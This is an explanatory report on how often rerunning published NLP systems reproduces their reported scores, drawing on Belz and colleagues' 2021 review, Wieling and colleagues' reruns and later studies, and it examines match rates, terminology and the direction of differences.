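# How often rerunning published NLP systems gives the same scores

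## What it means to rerun an NLP system under the same conditions

Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computer science that deals with programs for handling human language, such as translators, spam filters and graders of student essays. Researchers who build an NLP system usually publish a paper that describes it and reports one or more test scores. Other researchers compare their own systems against those scores, so it matters whether rerunning the original system would give the same scores.

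A computer that follows the same instructions on the same input should produce the same output. Rougier, Hinsen and colleagues (2017), in *Sustainable computational science*, say that exact reproduction should be trivial in theory but is very difficult in practice. For NLP, Belz, Shimorina and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing*, gathered 549 score pairs. A score pair is a published score together with the score a later run produced, or failed to produce, for the same quantity. It is a completed pair if the later run produced a score. Whether the two scores should agree depends on how similar the two runs were.

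### Training, testing and scoring

Most NLP systems learn from examples. To build a filter for abusive messages, for example, developers collect messages that people have labelled abusive or harmless and divide them into a training set and a test set. During training, a program adjusts the filter's internal numbers, called parameters, until the filter's labels agree as well as possible with the human labels on the training set. The developers also choose some settings by hand, such as how many times the program goes through the training set. After training, the filter labels the test set, which was not used in training, and a scoring script compares its labels with the human ones.

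Suppose the test set holds ten messages, four of them abusive. The filter flags three messages, two of which are abusive. It therefore labels seven messages correctly, the two abusive ones it flags and the five harmless ones it does not flag. Its accuracy, the share of correct labels, is 7/10 = 0.70. This is only 0.10 higher than the accuracy of a filter that never flags anything, which would be 0.60.

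F1 is harder to inflate in this way. It combines precision, the share of flagged messages that are abusive (here 2/3), with recall, the share of abusive messages that the filter flagged (2/4):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.57

The same calculation for the harmless messages gives 0.77. Papers often combine the two classes' scores into one figure. Macro-F1 is their plain average, 0.67, while weighted F1 weights each class by its size, which gives 0.69. The same ten labels can produce four different scores, depending on the formula.

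Translation has no single right answer, and the usual score, BLEU, measures overlap with a human translation. If the system writes "the cat sat on a mat" and the human wrote "the cat sat on the mat", the human version contains five of the system's six words, three of its five word pairs, two of its four three-word sequences and one of its three four-word sequences. BLEU takes the geometric mean of those four proportions, here 0.54, and lowers it when the system's text is shorter than the human one. In practice, the scoring script adds up the counts over a whole test set. The result can change depending on how the script splits text into words and whether it ignores capital letters.

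### What has to stay the same

Belz and colleagues list what a second team needs to match to get the published score: the code and data, every detail of the algorithms, the parameter settings, the versions of software and datasets, the random seeds, the computing environment and the hardware. The scoring script also needs to match.

Some conditions are easy to overlook. "The same data" means the same version of the dataset, split into the same training and test sets. Settings include choices that authors may not think worth reporting, such as how rare a word must be before the system ignores it, how the system breaks ties, or whether it converts capitals to lower case. Several of the studies that Belz and colleagues reviewed found that results depended surprisingly heavily on such choices.

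Many training programs start from random parameter values and shuffle the examples. The computer produces its "random" numbers with a formula that starts from a chosen number, called the random seed, and the same seed gives the same sequence. It gives the same trained system only if the rest of the program uses that sequence in the same order. A team that downloads the original trained parameters can skip training and repeat only the test.

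Software versions and hardware matter partly because computers use floating-point arithmetic, which stores fractions to a limited number of digits and rounds after each operation. Adding the same numbers in a different order can therefore change the last digit. Rougier and colleagues note that compilers, the programs that turn source code into machine instructions, apply the rules of this arithmetic slightly differently. Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by “Reproducible”?*, add that many mathematical operations are not guaranteed to give identical results across implementations and hardware.

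An essay grader that Sowmya Vajjala and Taraka Rama published in 2018 got different scores when other teams reran it under changed conditions. Its simplest version judges an essay only by its word count. Belz, in *A Metrological Perspective on Reproducibility in NLP*, lists eight weighted F1 scores for this version. Vajjala and Rama got 0.428, and four other teams got seven scores ranging from 0.426 to 0.600. The runs differed in how they set the random seed, in computing environment and in data split, and one used a different team's code. But even with the original code and data split, one team got 0.426 and two others got 0.574. Three of the four teams reported a fault in the scoring code, which computed macro-F1 instead of the weighted F1 described in the original paper, and Belz thinks this may explain the spread. If so, much of the disagreement came from how the scores were calculated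 rather than how the system graded essays.

### Running the authors' code and rebuilding the system

Often a second team cannot run the original code at all. In a survey cited by Rougier and colleagues, Christian Collberg and co-workers tried to build the software behind 515 computing papers and got 102 to run. Collberg's team did not check whether those 102 gave the published results. Rougier and colleagues name three frequent obstacles: lost software or data, the lack of a similar enough computing environment, and poor instructions.

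Researchers can instead rewrite the program from the description in the paper. Rougier and colleagues report a case from computational neuroscience in which two researchers needed a published model whose author had left the laboratory a few months earlier. The paper was incomplete and partly inaccurate, and the 6,000 lines of source code they eventually obtained would not compile. They rebuilt the model in another programming language, which took three months and 250 lines of code.

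Rerunning the original code tests something different from rebuilding the system from the paper. A successful rerun confirms that the original team recorded what the code needs to run, but it repeats any mistake in the code. A successful rebuild is stronger evidence for the result, because two teams are unlikely to make the same serious mistake independently, and it confirms that the paper describes the method well enough to follow. A failed rebuild is harder to interpret because the second team has usually had to guess at missing details, and without the original code it may never find out which guess was wrong.

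Belz and colleagues include studies that ran the original code and studies that recreated it, provided the team tried to reproduce the system and its evaluation as exactly as it could. From here on, "rerun" covers both.

### Conflicting definitions of "reproducible" and "replicable"

The obvious names for these two activities would be "reproduction" and "replication". Unfortunately researchers disagree about which is which.

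The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, puts badges on papers whose results another team has confirmed. Until May 2020, "Results Replicated" meant that the other team had used the authors' own code and data, and "Results Reproduced" meant that it had developed its own. ACM then swapped the two meanings. In *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), ACM explained that it wanted to match usage in other sciences, after discussions with the US National Information Standards Organization, and called the change "relatively minor". ACM did not update the badges on older papers, so a "Replicated" badge from 2019 means what a "Reproduced" badge means in 2021. The Turing Way, an online handbook on reproducible research, still gives the older definitions as ACM's.

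For Rougier and colleagues, reproducing means running the same software on the same input and getting the same results, while replicating means writing new software and getting results "similar enough to be considered equivalent". They note that some of their co-authors disagree with this choice of terms. Kirstie Whitaker also distinguishes between using the same data and using different data, which gives her four terms. Belz and colleagues' version of her table labels the two dimensions "code" and "data", while a slide by Whitaker (2020) uses the broader term "analysis" instead of "code".

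| | The authors' code on the same data | Newly written code |
|---|---|---|
| ACM, until May 2020 | Replicated | Reproduced |
| ACM, since May 2020 | Reproduced | Replicated |
| Rougier and colleagues | Reproduced | Replicated |
| Whitaker | Reproducible | Robust (same data) or generalisable (different data) |

For Whitaker, "replicable" describes something the other definitions do not single out: the same code gives a similar answer on different data.

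Cohen, Xia and colleagues draw another distinction in *Three Dimensions of Reproducibility in Natural Language Processing*. They call an experiment replicable if someone can repeat it, whatever the result, and apply "reproducible" to the outcome, which may be a value, a finding or a conclusion. One of their own studies was replicable but only partly reproducible. They had put all the code and data online, and a student repeated the work closely enough to find a bug, but they later failed to obtain their published value for how often negation occurs in a set of texts. Two of them had also helped write a journal editorial defining the terms, and sent in a correction reversing two of the definitions before the editorial appeared.

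Usage has not settled since then either. Raff and colleagues reviewed 101 machine-learning papers published since 2017 whose authors presented them as work on repeatability, reproducibility or replicability, and sorted the papers into eight topics. The three topics that correspond to ACM's terms together account for about 45% of the papers. The largest single topic, at about 20%, is how to choose the better of two models.

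### Repeatability and reproducibility as properties of measurements

Belz and colleagues avoid the problem by borrowing from metrology, the science of measurement. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) publishes the field's standard dictionary, the *International Vocabulary of Metrology*, now in its third edition (JCGM, 2012). According to the minutes of its *28th Meeting* (2026), the committee decided to put the draft of a fourth edition to a six-month vote.

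The definitions of repeatability and reproducibility both use measurement precision, which JCGM defines as the "closeness of agreement" between values from repeated measurements of the same or similar objects under specified conditions. This is unrelated to the precision used to calculate F1. Repeatability is measurement precision under "repeatability conditions", where the procedure, operators, measuring system, operating conditions and location all stay the same and the measurements follow one another within a short time. Reproducibility is measurement precision under "reproducibility conditions", which include different places, operators and measuring systems.

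Belz puts this into symbols. A measurement takes a quantity *m* (weighted F1, say), an object *O* (the system), a time *t* and a set of conditions *C*, and returns a value *v*. For *n* measurements under identical conditions,

repeatability = Precision(*v*₁, *v*₂, …, *v*ₙ), where each *v*ᵢ comes from (*m*, *O*, *t*ᵢ, *C*)

Reproducibility has the same formula, except that *C* becomes *C*ᵢ because at least one condition differs between measurements. The dictionary does not specify how to calculate precision, and Belz uses a small-sample version of the coefficient of variation, written CV*.

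Repeatability and reproducibility, in this sense, describe a set of measurements rather than a paper, a system or a conclusion. Assessing either takes at least two scores, just as it takes more than one weighing to show how steady a scale is. The result is a matter of degree, and it means little unless someone states which conditions were the same. Definitions from computing tend to leave those conditions vague.

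Applied strictly, the metrological definition of repeatability would exclude nearly every rerun in the NLP literature, because a different team counts as a different operator and usually works in a different place, often years later. Belz acknowledges that for most existing reruns, too little information about the conditions survives to assess repeatability. Belz and colleagues rename the dictionary's two terms to make them more recognisable to NLP researchers, and this report uses their names from here on. Reproduction under same conditions is a rerun that tries to keep the system, data and evaluation as they were. Reproduction under varied conditions changes something on purpose, for example by testing an English essay grader on Czech essays. "Same" describes the second team's aim, and the rerun can fall far short of it, as the essay grader that counted words shows.

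### When two scores count as the same

The simplest test of whether a rerun gives the same score is exact match, meaning that the new score equals the published one at the precision printed in the paper. If the original run gave 0.8714 and the rerun 0.8688, the scores match when rounded to two decimals (both are 0.87) but not when rounded to three (0.871 and 0.869). Rounding can also make nearly identical scores fail to match, since 0.8749 and 0.8751 become 0.87 and 0.88 at two decimals.

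Rounding hides more differences when the test set is larger. With 50 test messages, accuracy can only change in steps of 0.02, so two decimals show every change. With 1,000 messages, it changes in steps of 0.001, so a score printed as 0.87 could be any of ten different results. All else being equal, papers that print fewer digits will appear to reproduce better.

Even when unrounded, equal scores do not prove that the system behaved identically. If the filter in the earlier example were retrained and caught the other two abusive messages instead, while wrongly flagging a different harmless one, its accuracy would still be 0.70 and its F1 0.57.

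Exact match is also stricter than what many scientists ask for. Plesser (2018), in *Reproducibility vs. Replicability*, describes the ideal as obtaining the same results "within the margins of experimental error". ACM's badge rules, which Belz and colleagues reprint, require results to agree within a tolerance acceptable for the type of experiment, and any differences should not change the paper's main claims. However, there is no agreed tolerance for NLP scores, so someone has to choose one. Exact match avoids that choice and is easy to count across many studies, but it treats a rerun that is off by 0.0002 the same as one that is off by 0.2.

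## How often a rerun gives exactly the same score

In the main pooled count of NLP reruns, Belz and colleagues found that 77 of 513 new scores (about 15%) were identical to the published ones. But 60 of those matches came from one study, and only about one in 25 of the scores from the other studies matched.

### How Belz and colleagues built the pool

Belz and colleagues first searched paper titles in the ACL Anthology, the online archive of the Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs many of the main NLP conferences. They searched for "reproduc" and "replica", which catch words such as "reproducing" and "replication", and found 47 papers. They dropped 12, most of which dealt with annotation or with replicating data. They then added 25 papers from other NLP and machine-learning outlets and seven from other fields, for a total of 67.

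Of the 67 papers, 18 contain usable scores from reproduction under the same conditions, according to slides for a talk on the review, Belz, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in NLP*. Another nine contain scores from reproduction under varied conditions, which the review treats separately. Several of the 18 papers rerun more than one system, so together they form 34 pairs of an original paper and a rerun paper. The pairs involve 29 different original papers, because a few systems were rerun more than once.

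Belz and colleagues took from each pair the scores for which the system, method and outcome were clear enough to compare, leaving out some scores from a few papers. This gave 549 score pairs. In 36 of them, the rerun produced no score, for example because the code did not work or the team ran out of time or computing resources. The other 513 are the completed pairs.

A title search finds papers labeled as reproductions. Researchers also rerun older systems to compare them with their own, but they usually report those scores in papers whose titles don't mention reproduction. It is hard to tell which way the missing reruns bias the count. Some teams may get exactly the published scores and see nothing worth writing up, and others can't get the code to run and so have no scores to report.

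About three-quarters of the completed pairs come from REPROLANG, a 2020 shared task, in which several teams tackle set problems under common rules. The organisers selected 11 papers, some through an open call, and asked teams to reproduce them. Each team submitted a report and its software in a Docker container, which packages a program with the other software it needs. Reviewers ran the code and checked that no team had written the expected results into it. Of the 18 submissions, 11 met the requirements. Because of this review, careless work by the second team is a less likely explanation for mismatches here than in unreviewed reruns.

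### Why the usual figure is 14.03%

The review gives the share of identical scores as 14.03% and describes it as a share of the 513 completed pairs. The arithmetic does not fit that description:

77 / 513 = 15.01%

77 / 549 = 14.03%

The published percentage therefore counts the 36 reruns without a score as failures to match. The slides also mix the two totals. They give the 436 pairs with different scores as 85.97%, but 436 is 84.99% of 513. The 85.97% figure is 472 out of 549, where 472 is the 436 pairs plus the 36 missing scores.

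Someone about to download a system may want to know how often such attempts end in the published score, which is the percentage that counts failed runs. For someone who already has a new score and wants to know how unusual a mismatch is, the relevant figure is 15.0%, which excludes failed runs. The two figures are close only because the pool contains few failed runs.

Later papers have repeated the 14.03% and also misapplied another percentage from the review. The rerun was worse in 258 of the 436 pairs with different scores, or 59.2%. *Reproducibility Issues for BERT-based Evaluation Metrics* (2022) gives 59.2% as the share of all reproduced values that were worse, and *From Guidelines to Practice* (2026) gives it as the share of all cases. The rerun was actually worse in 50.3% of all completed pairs.

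### Where the 77 matches come from

An appendix to the review lists the 34 paper pairs with a short summary of their scores. Most of the matches come from *Reproducibility in Computational Linguistics*, in which Wieling, Rawee and van Noord (2018) reran systems from ten papers. Three other groups of reruns are large. In the first, four teams reran Vajjala and Rama's essay grader. In the second, two teams reran a method by Mikel Artetxe and co-workers that matches words across languages using word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent words). In the third, one researcher reran a tagger, a program that labels each word with its part of speech and grammatical form.

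| Reruns | Completed pairs | Identical | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wieling and colleagues, ten papers | 94 | 60 | 64% |
| Essay grader, four teams | 184 | 7 | 4% |
| Word embeddings, two teams | 102 | 9 | 9% |
| Tagger, one researcher | 87 | 0 | 0% |
| All other reruns | 45 | 2 | 4% |
| Total, adding up the appendix | 512 | 78 | 15% |

These sums differ from the totals in the text of the review, but not by enough to matter. The appendix yields 78 identical scores instead of 77, 179 better instead of 178, 255 worse instead of 258, and 35 missing instead of 36. The sums differ partly because three rows in the appendix describe a difference without giving the number of scores, and each of those rows is counted here as one worse score.

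The four large groups supply 467 of the completed pairs, or 91%. More than a third of the pairs come from the essay grader, because four teams each reran the same 46 scores. Those 46 scores come from variants of one program, so a different software version or a fault in the scoring code can shift many of them at once. The pairs are therefore much weaker evidence about NLP in general than 513 unrelated scores would be.

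The overall percentage depends heavily on which studies are included. Without Wieling and colleagues' reruns, 17 of 419 completed pairs match, or 4%. Leaving out only one of the ten papers they reran, by Qiaozi Gao and co-workers, removes 44 matches and leaves 33 in 441, or 7%. Averaging the share of identical scores across paper pairs, so that a paper with two scores counts as much as one with 80, gives about 19% for the 30 paper pairs with at least one completed score. Nobody chose these papers to be representative, so the true frequency of exact matches across published NLP systems could easily lie outside the range from 4% to 19%.

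Every score matched in only two of the 34 pairs, which had three scores in total. Percy Liang, Michael Jordan and Dan Klein's question-answering system had two, and a program by Ana Brassard and co-workers that picks out the unstated assumption behind an argument had one. No score matched in 22 pairs, including four in which the rerun produced no scores.

Whether a pair counts as a match can also depend on when the second team stops. Daniel Bikel rebuilt a parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of sentences, from the details Michael Collins published in 1999. Bikel's version made 11% more errors than Collins had reported, but he later obtained the same results with Collins's help. Help from the original author does not always produce a match. Marieke van Erp and Lourens van der Meij had feedback from Nuno Freire on a system that finds names in text, but their F-score stayed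 20 points below the published one.

### How willing authors were to share their code

Wieling and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether NLP researchers would share what others need for a rerun. They took all 395 full papers from the ACL's annual meetings of 2011 and 2016 and checked each for working links to its data and source code. If something was missing, they emailed the first author in September 2017. If the first author sent neither the files nor an explanation, they wrote to all the authors in October.

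Wieling and colleagues worded their emails so that recipients would think someone was about to reproduce their study. They believed that asking only whether authors were willing to share would have produced an overoptimistic answer, and more than a dozen authors did promise files that never arrived. The emails also mentioned that one sender was a past president of the ACL. Wieling and colleagues therefore regard their success rate as an upper limit on what an ordinary researcher could expect.

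Data was easier to get than code. Among papers that used data, 64% of those from 2011 and 79% of those from 2016 had a working link or named a dataset that others could obtain. The emails raised these shares to 76% and 86%. For code, 19% of the 2011 papers and 36% of the 2016 papers had a working link, and the emails raised these shares to 33% and 59%.

When Wieling and colleagues had to ask for code, they received it for 18% of the 2011 papers and 36% of the 2016 papers. Their abstract gives the share as about a third, but this is true only of 2016, and the share for both years together is 28%. They received no code for the other 187 papers. For 88 of these, the authors said they could not share it, typically because they had changed employer, used a company's private tools or lost the files. For another 75, no one replied.

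### The ten papers that Wieling and colleagues reran

Wieling and colleagues chose ten of the papers with both data and code, five from each year. They chose at random, except for one 2016 paper whose authors, Garrett Nicolai and Grzegorz Kondrak, had asked to take part. Josine Rawee, then a master's student, ran all ten systems on an ordinary laptop, following the paper and whatever came with the code. If the code did not run or the results differed from the published ones, the team asked the authors for help.

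The limit was eight hours of human time per paper. Computing time was not supposed to count, but Nicolai and Kondrak's models trained so slowly that Rawee could check only two of their scores.

| Original paper | Task | Hours | Result of the rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and co-workers, 2011 | Answering questions | 4 | Both scores identical |
| He and co-workers, 2011 | Judging whether a text is positive or negative | not stated | 94.8 instead of 94.98 |
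| Branavan and co-workers, 2011 | Learning to play a game from its manual | not stated | No scores, because the scripts gave no output |
| Nakov and Ng, 2011 | Translation | not stated | No scores, because the scripts did not work |
| Sauper and co-workers, 2011 | Finding the topics of texts | 8 | No scores within the time limit |
| Coavoux and Crabbé, 2016 | Parsing | 5.5 | Nine scores identical, the rest missing |
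| Gao and co-workers, 2016 | Linking words for the participants in an action to a scene | 2 | 44 of 72 scores identical |
| Hu and co-workers, 2016 | Judging positive or negative, finding names | 3.5 | One score identical, the other 89.1 instead of 89.3 |
| Nicolai and Kondrak, 2016 | Reducing words to their basic forms | 8 | 94.8 instead of 98.5, 80.8 instead of 82.3, the rest missing |
| Tian and co-workers, 2016 | Completing sentences | 3.5 | Four of six scores identical |

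By Belz and colleagues' count, Wieling and colleagues tried to reproduce 120 scores. Of the results, 60 were identical, 12 were better and 22 were worse, and the reruns produced no score for the other 26. The count relies partly on a spreadsheet that accompanies the article, and it does not always agree with the article. For Coavoux and Crabbé's parser, the article describes one missing value out of ten, while Belz and colleagues list nine out of 18, because the parser did not finish for four languages. This discrepancy affects the number of missing scores but not the number of identical ones. Belz and colleagues also say it is unclear how Wieling and colleagues decided which scores to attempt.

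Wieling and colleagues judged whole papers instead of individual scores. They found that one of the ten papers, Liang's, reproduced exactly. They counted six, including Liang's, as approximately reproduced, meaning the new scores were within two percentage points of the published ones. They reached six only by disregarding the parser's missing value and some of Gao's results. Depending on the measure, the same ten reruns therefore give a reproduction rate of 10% or 60% of papers, 50% of attempted scores, or 64% of completed scores.

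The results for Gao and co-workers' system also show how the size of a test set affects exact matching. On the full data, two of its four accuracy scores were identical and the other two were off by 0.7 and 1.1 points. Most of the 72 scores seem to be accuracies for single verbs, each based on six to 58 examples. With six examples, accuracy can take only seven values, so an exact match is easy to get. One changed answer then moves the accuracy by 16.7 points, the largest deviation that Wieling and colleagues report for these verbs. If the two counts cover the same results, about 42 of the 77 matches in the whole pool come from test sets of 58 examples or fewer.

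Small test sets do not fully explain the study's high match rate. Without Gao's paper, 16 of the remaining 22 completed scores (73%) were identical. The high rate also does not depend on a few papers with many scores. If each paper counts equally, the average share of identical scores is 54% for the seven papers in Wieling and colleagues' study that gave any scores, compared with 8% for the rest of the pool.

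### Does running the authors' code explain the matches?

Wieling and colleagues always ran the original code on the original data, whereas some of the other teams in the pool rebuilt all or part of the system from its description. This difference may suggest that a rerun usually gives the published score when the original code is available. Bikel's first attempt at the parser is consistent with this, since the missing details accounted for the extra errors.

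Results for two of the ten papers suggest that the surrounding software also matters. The system by Yulan He and co-workers runs on MALLET, a collection of machine-learning programs. With the version they had used, the rerun came within 0.2 points of the published score. With the newest version, the score fell to 83.3, a drop of more than 11 points, which He and co-workers had also noticed. Liang and co-workers had put their work on CodaLab, a website where researchers can keep code, data and the commands that produced each result together. Theirs was the only paper of the ten in which every score matched.

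But access to the code is not enough to guarantee the same scores. Most of the teams that reran the essay grader also used its original code, and only seven of their 184 scores were identical. In *Quantifying Reproducibility in NLP and ML*, Belz (2021) recalls that Sören Sonnenburg and co-workers expected in 2007 that sharing the full code would make reproducibility "quite easy to achieve". Belz replies that reruns often fail to give the same scores even with full sharing and the authors' help.

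A more recent rerun produced few matches even though its conditions were close to ideal. Lorandi and Belz (2024), in *Reproducing the Metric-Based Evaluation of a Set of Controllable Text Generation Techniques*, reran systems that write text on a required topic or with a required sentiment, while avoiding toxic language. They used the original authors' code and trained models to generate new texts, then scored them mostly with the original authors' scripts.

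Lorandi and Belz write in their introduction that all but one of the score pairs differ, but their tables contain seven identical pairs out of 44. Fourteen of the 44 pairs are not comparisons with published scores. The original authors had not released the scripts for two of the measures, so Lorandi and Belz wrote their own and applied them to both the old and the new texts. Of the 30 published scores that remain, five (17%) were the same in the rerun.

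Lorandi and Belz had to make a choice that affected the outcome of their rerun. The original paper says that Perspective, a Google service, measured how toxic the texts were, but the authors' script uses a different classifier. Lorandi and Belz tried both and kept the classifier because its scores were closer to the published ones. This was reasonable, since the authors had probably used it too, but it means that Lorandi and Belz chose the evaluation partly because it agreed with the result they were checking.

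Wieling and colleagues' match rate is consistent with supplied code helping, but it cannot show how much, because their ten papers also differ from the others in the pool in the kinds of systems, the size of the test sets and the amount of help from authors. A fair test would have some teams run the original code and others rebuild the same systems. No study in the pool comes close to that design on a useful scale.

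### What happens when only papers with code can enter

Papers whose code was still unavailable after all the emails could not be among the ten. This excluded 187 of the 366 papers that had used code, slightly more than half. The success rate for the ten therefore applies only to papers that someone could try to rerun.

A rough calculation gives an idea of the effect. Two of the five papers from 2011 and four of the five from 2016 reproduced approximately. If they were typical of papers with code, and if papers without code count as failures, the shares for all papers that used code would be

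2011: 2/5 × 33% = 13%

2016: 4/5 × 59% = 47%

Across both years, counting the unavailable papers lowers the success rate from 60% to about a third. Samples of five are far too small for a reliable estimate, but counting unavailable papers would make a large difference with almost any sample.

Authors who share their code may also differ from those who do not. Wieling and colleagues found that papers from 2016 with a link to their code had a median of eight citations, against six for papers without one. For 2011 the medians were 60 and 30, although that difference was not statistically significant. Sharing code might attract citations, but they point out that authors who provide links may have planned their work more carefully. If so, the missing papers would probably do worse than the ten when rerun, even if their code turned up.

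### Reruns that end without a score

Wieling and colleagues account for 26 of the 36 failed runs in the 2021 pool, and one of the teams working on word embeddings accounts for eight more. The appendix also mentions a hate speech detector that Paula Fortuna and co-workers could not rerun under the same conditions because of a problem in its code.

At least 17 scores are missing because a run took too long, and another nine because the parser did not finish. A faster computer or more time would presumably have produced some of these scores. Only about eight are missing because scripts did not work or gave no output.

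The number of failures depends heavily on whether one counts scores or papers. Nakov and Ng's translation paper, whose scripts did not work at all, seems to contribute only one failed score to the total of 26, while the game-playing paper contributes seven. A broken program produces none of its paper's scores, so counting by score makes sense only if someone lists all the scores the program should have produced. Counting by paper avoids this problem, and by that count three of Wieling and colleagues' ten papers yielded no scores.

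Arvan, Pina and Parde (2022) had much less success in a later, equally small study, *Reproducibility in Computational Linguistics*. They picked eight papers at random from EMNLP 2021, another large NLP conference, where 723 of more than 1,300 papers linked to their code. They followed the authors' instructions, tried to repair what was broken and contacted the authors when they got stuck. They counted an attempt as successful if it produced any results at all, and two of the eight did.

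The six failures had mostly mundane causes. One program stopped with an error after about an hour. Another needed a file of word embeddings that was no longer online. Two papers came with code but no indication of which parts to run. A fifth system trained successfully, but its evaluation relied on an old scoring package that Arvan and colleagues could not install. The sixth failed because parts of the computation ended up on different processors. Its authors sent a fix, but too late for the team to test it.

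Six of the eight papers came with instructions, a list of required software, and scripts for training and evaluation, but four of those six still failed. Arvan and colleagues suggest that conferences should ask for artifacts that include all the software they need to run, and should test them before publication. They admit that their lack of expertise may have contributed to the failures, and that they might have got some of the systems working with more time.

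None of the six scores that Arvan and colleagues report for the two working systems equals the published one. But these scores are poor evidence about how often reruns match exactly. Five of them come from models trained on only 16 examples, and the published figures are averages over five runs. The sixth comes from a system whose developers trained it for 200 passes through the data. Arvan and colleagues had the resources for only one pass, and they got an accuracy of 87.72 instead of the published 90.52.

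Researchers' own accounts suggest that such trouble is normal. *Evolving Stances on Reproducibility* (Thomson, Reiter and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 149 NLP and machine-learning researchers in 2024. Of the 120 who had tried to recreate other people's research in the previous five years, 102 had difficulty obtaining code, data or other resources, and 103 had difficulty running them. A pool of 549 attempts in which only 36 (less than 7%) ended without a score therefore almost certainly understates how often reruns fail.

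### Later counts

No one seems to have published a newer pooled count of exact matches for NLP systems. Thomson and colleagues say that systematic reviews combining several studies "barely exist" in NLP and machine learning. Belz (2025), in *QRA++*, still cites the 513 pairs and adds that shared tasks on reproduction have since produced several hundred more.

Nearly all of the newer pairs come from human evaluations, in which people read a system's output and rate it. *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) describes eight reruns, all of this kind. In one of them, new raters judged the readability of automatically written questions and answers about children's stories, and the average for the main system fell from 4.71 to 3.85 on a five-point scale. Exact matches are rare when different people do the rating. Such reruns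 also reveal little about whether the system would behave the same way again, so adding them to the 513 pairs would not improve the estimate.

In the 2024 survey, 42% of the researchers who had tried to recreate other people's work said they always or frequently got broadly the same results. For their own earlier work, 76 of 82 said so. Broadly similar results are much easier to get than an exact match, and the survey relied on people's memories of past attempts instead of counting matching scores, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the 15% figure.

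Two studies cover machine learning in general, and their results differ widely. *ReproBridge* (2026) compares 1,463 scores from 36 papers at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, and finds 70.3% of them numerically compatible with the published values. *PaperDoctor* (2026) turns claims from ICML papers into 167 plans for reruns, of which 132 ran and 19 matched the reported number.

The last figure is 14.4% of the plans that ran. Its closeness to the 14.03% from 2021 is a coincidence, because the 2021 percentage includes failed runs and the 2026 one doesn't. With the failed plans included, the 2026 share is 11.4%. The 70.3% already includes failed runs, but "numerically compatible" is a looser standard than identical. The 36 papers are also only those left after 14 others were excluded, six because code or other artifacts were missing and eight because they required too much computing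 power or access to closed models.

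## Whether reruns come out worse or better

When a rerun gives a different score, the new score is more often worse than better. Among the 436 differing pairs in the 2021 pool, Belz and colleagues counted 258 worse scores (59.2%) and 178 better ones (40.8%). If each pair were a separate coin toss, we would expect about 218 worse scores, with a standard deviation of about 10. The actual count is 3.8 standard deviations higher, and chance alone would produce a split this uneven about once in 8,000 tries.

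Belz and colleagues wrote that it was unclear why reruns under the same conditions should score worse more often than better, and in the slides for their talk they listed the question for future work. They also warned readers not to hold a worse score against the original work, because a second team can rarely recreate the exact conditions and another rerun of the same system may give a different score.

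### Three systems supply most of the differing scores

The appendix to the review, with its slightly different totals, shows where these scores come from.

| Reruns | Worse | Better | Share worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay grader, four teams | 102 | 75 | 58% |
| Word embeddings, two teams | 28 | 65 | 30% |
| Tagger, one researcher | 78 | 9 | 90% |
| Wieling and colleagues, ten papers | 22 | 12 | 65% |
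| All other reruns | 25 | 18 | 58% |

The tagger alone accounts for nearly all of the imbalance. Without it, the totals in the text of the review fall to 180 worse and 169 better, or 52% worse. That is 0.6 standard deviations from an even split, a difference that chance could easily produce.

Leaving out the most lopsided study always pulls the split towards even, so the 52% without it is not a fairer estimate than the 59% with it. Leaving out the word embeddings instead would be just as justified, and 67% of the remaining scores would then be worse. But if NLP reruns generally had a strong tendency to come out worse, the result should not depend this much on one researcher's rerun of one program.

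The coin-toss calculation is wrong because it assumes the tagger's 87 scores are independent, when together they could provide as little evidence as a single toss. Like the essay grader's scores, they come from one program, so a single flaw in the setup can lower nearly all of them at once.

### Khoe's rerun of the tagger

Bohnet, McDonald and colleagues (2018) presented the tagger in *Morphosyntactic Tagging with a Meta-BiLSTM Model over Context Sensitive Token Encodings*. One part reads a sentence character by character, another reads it word by word, and a third combines their output. The tagger handles parts of speech and morphological features, such as number and tense, as separate tasks. Khoe (2020) reran it for the REPROLANG shared task in *Reproducing a Morphosyntactic Tagger with a Meta-BiLSTM Model*. The rerun covered 41 datasets for parts of speech and 46 for morphological features,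 leaving out those where the task was trivial or the labels had no meaning.

Khoe had the original datasets, the word embeddings and the official scoring script. The paper did not link to any code, but Khoe found some on Google's GitHub page. Khoe chose not to contact Bohnet and colleagues, relying instead on what they had published and on the first author's answers to other GitHub users.

The code on GitHub differed from the paper in at least one important way. It trained the three parts of the tagger one after another, and no setting could change this, whereas in the paper each pass through the training data updates all three. Bohnet and colleagues report that training the combining part alongside the other two, instead of after them, improved accuracy.

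The paper gave no rule for when to stop training, so Khoe used the one on GitHub. Some runs used a graphics processor and others did not, so the runs used different versions of the software library TensorFlow, and their batch sizes (the amount of text processed before each update) differed eightfold. The paper and GitHub also gave different sizes for the tagger's network. Khoe tried both, and Belz and colleagues used the results for the sizes in the paper.

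With those sizes, the average F1 fell from 91.20 to 90.88 for parts of speech and from 93.64 to 93.25 for morphological features. Only eight of the 87 scores fell by more than one point. The largest drop was for parts of speech in Ancient Greek, from 86.51 to 84.56, while the score for morphological features in Hindi rose by 1.75 points. A recount of Khoe's tables gives 77 worse scores and 10 better ones, compared with 78 and 9 in the review. The smaller network from GitHub gave almost the same split, with 76 worse, 10 better and one identical.

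Random variation between training runs is unlikely to explain the lower scores. Each dataset has a separately trained tagger, so chance should have raised about as many scores as it lowered. When Bohnet and colleagues trained the part-of-speech tagger ten times on each of five datasets, the scores had standard deviations of only 0.05 to 0.22 points on development data, which is set aside for choosing between versions of a system. For Ancient Greek, the drop in Khoe's rerun was almost nine times the standard deviation. A cause that affected most datasets at once is more plausible, and the changed training schedule is an obvious candidate.

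Even small differences can matter when they are all drops. On the datasets that Khoe used, Bohnet and colleagues had beaten an earlier part-of-speech tagger by an average of 0.29 points, and the rerun eliminated that lead.

### Counting papers instead of scores

Counting each paper pair once, by whether most of its differing scores are worse or better, reduces the influence of large studies. Seven of the 34 pairs have no differing scores. Of the other 27, 17 lean worse, eight lean better and two are even. If each pair were equally likely to lean either way, the probability of a split at least this uneven would be 0.11 by a sign test, which is too high to rule out chance by the usual standard of 0.05.

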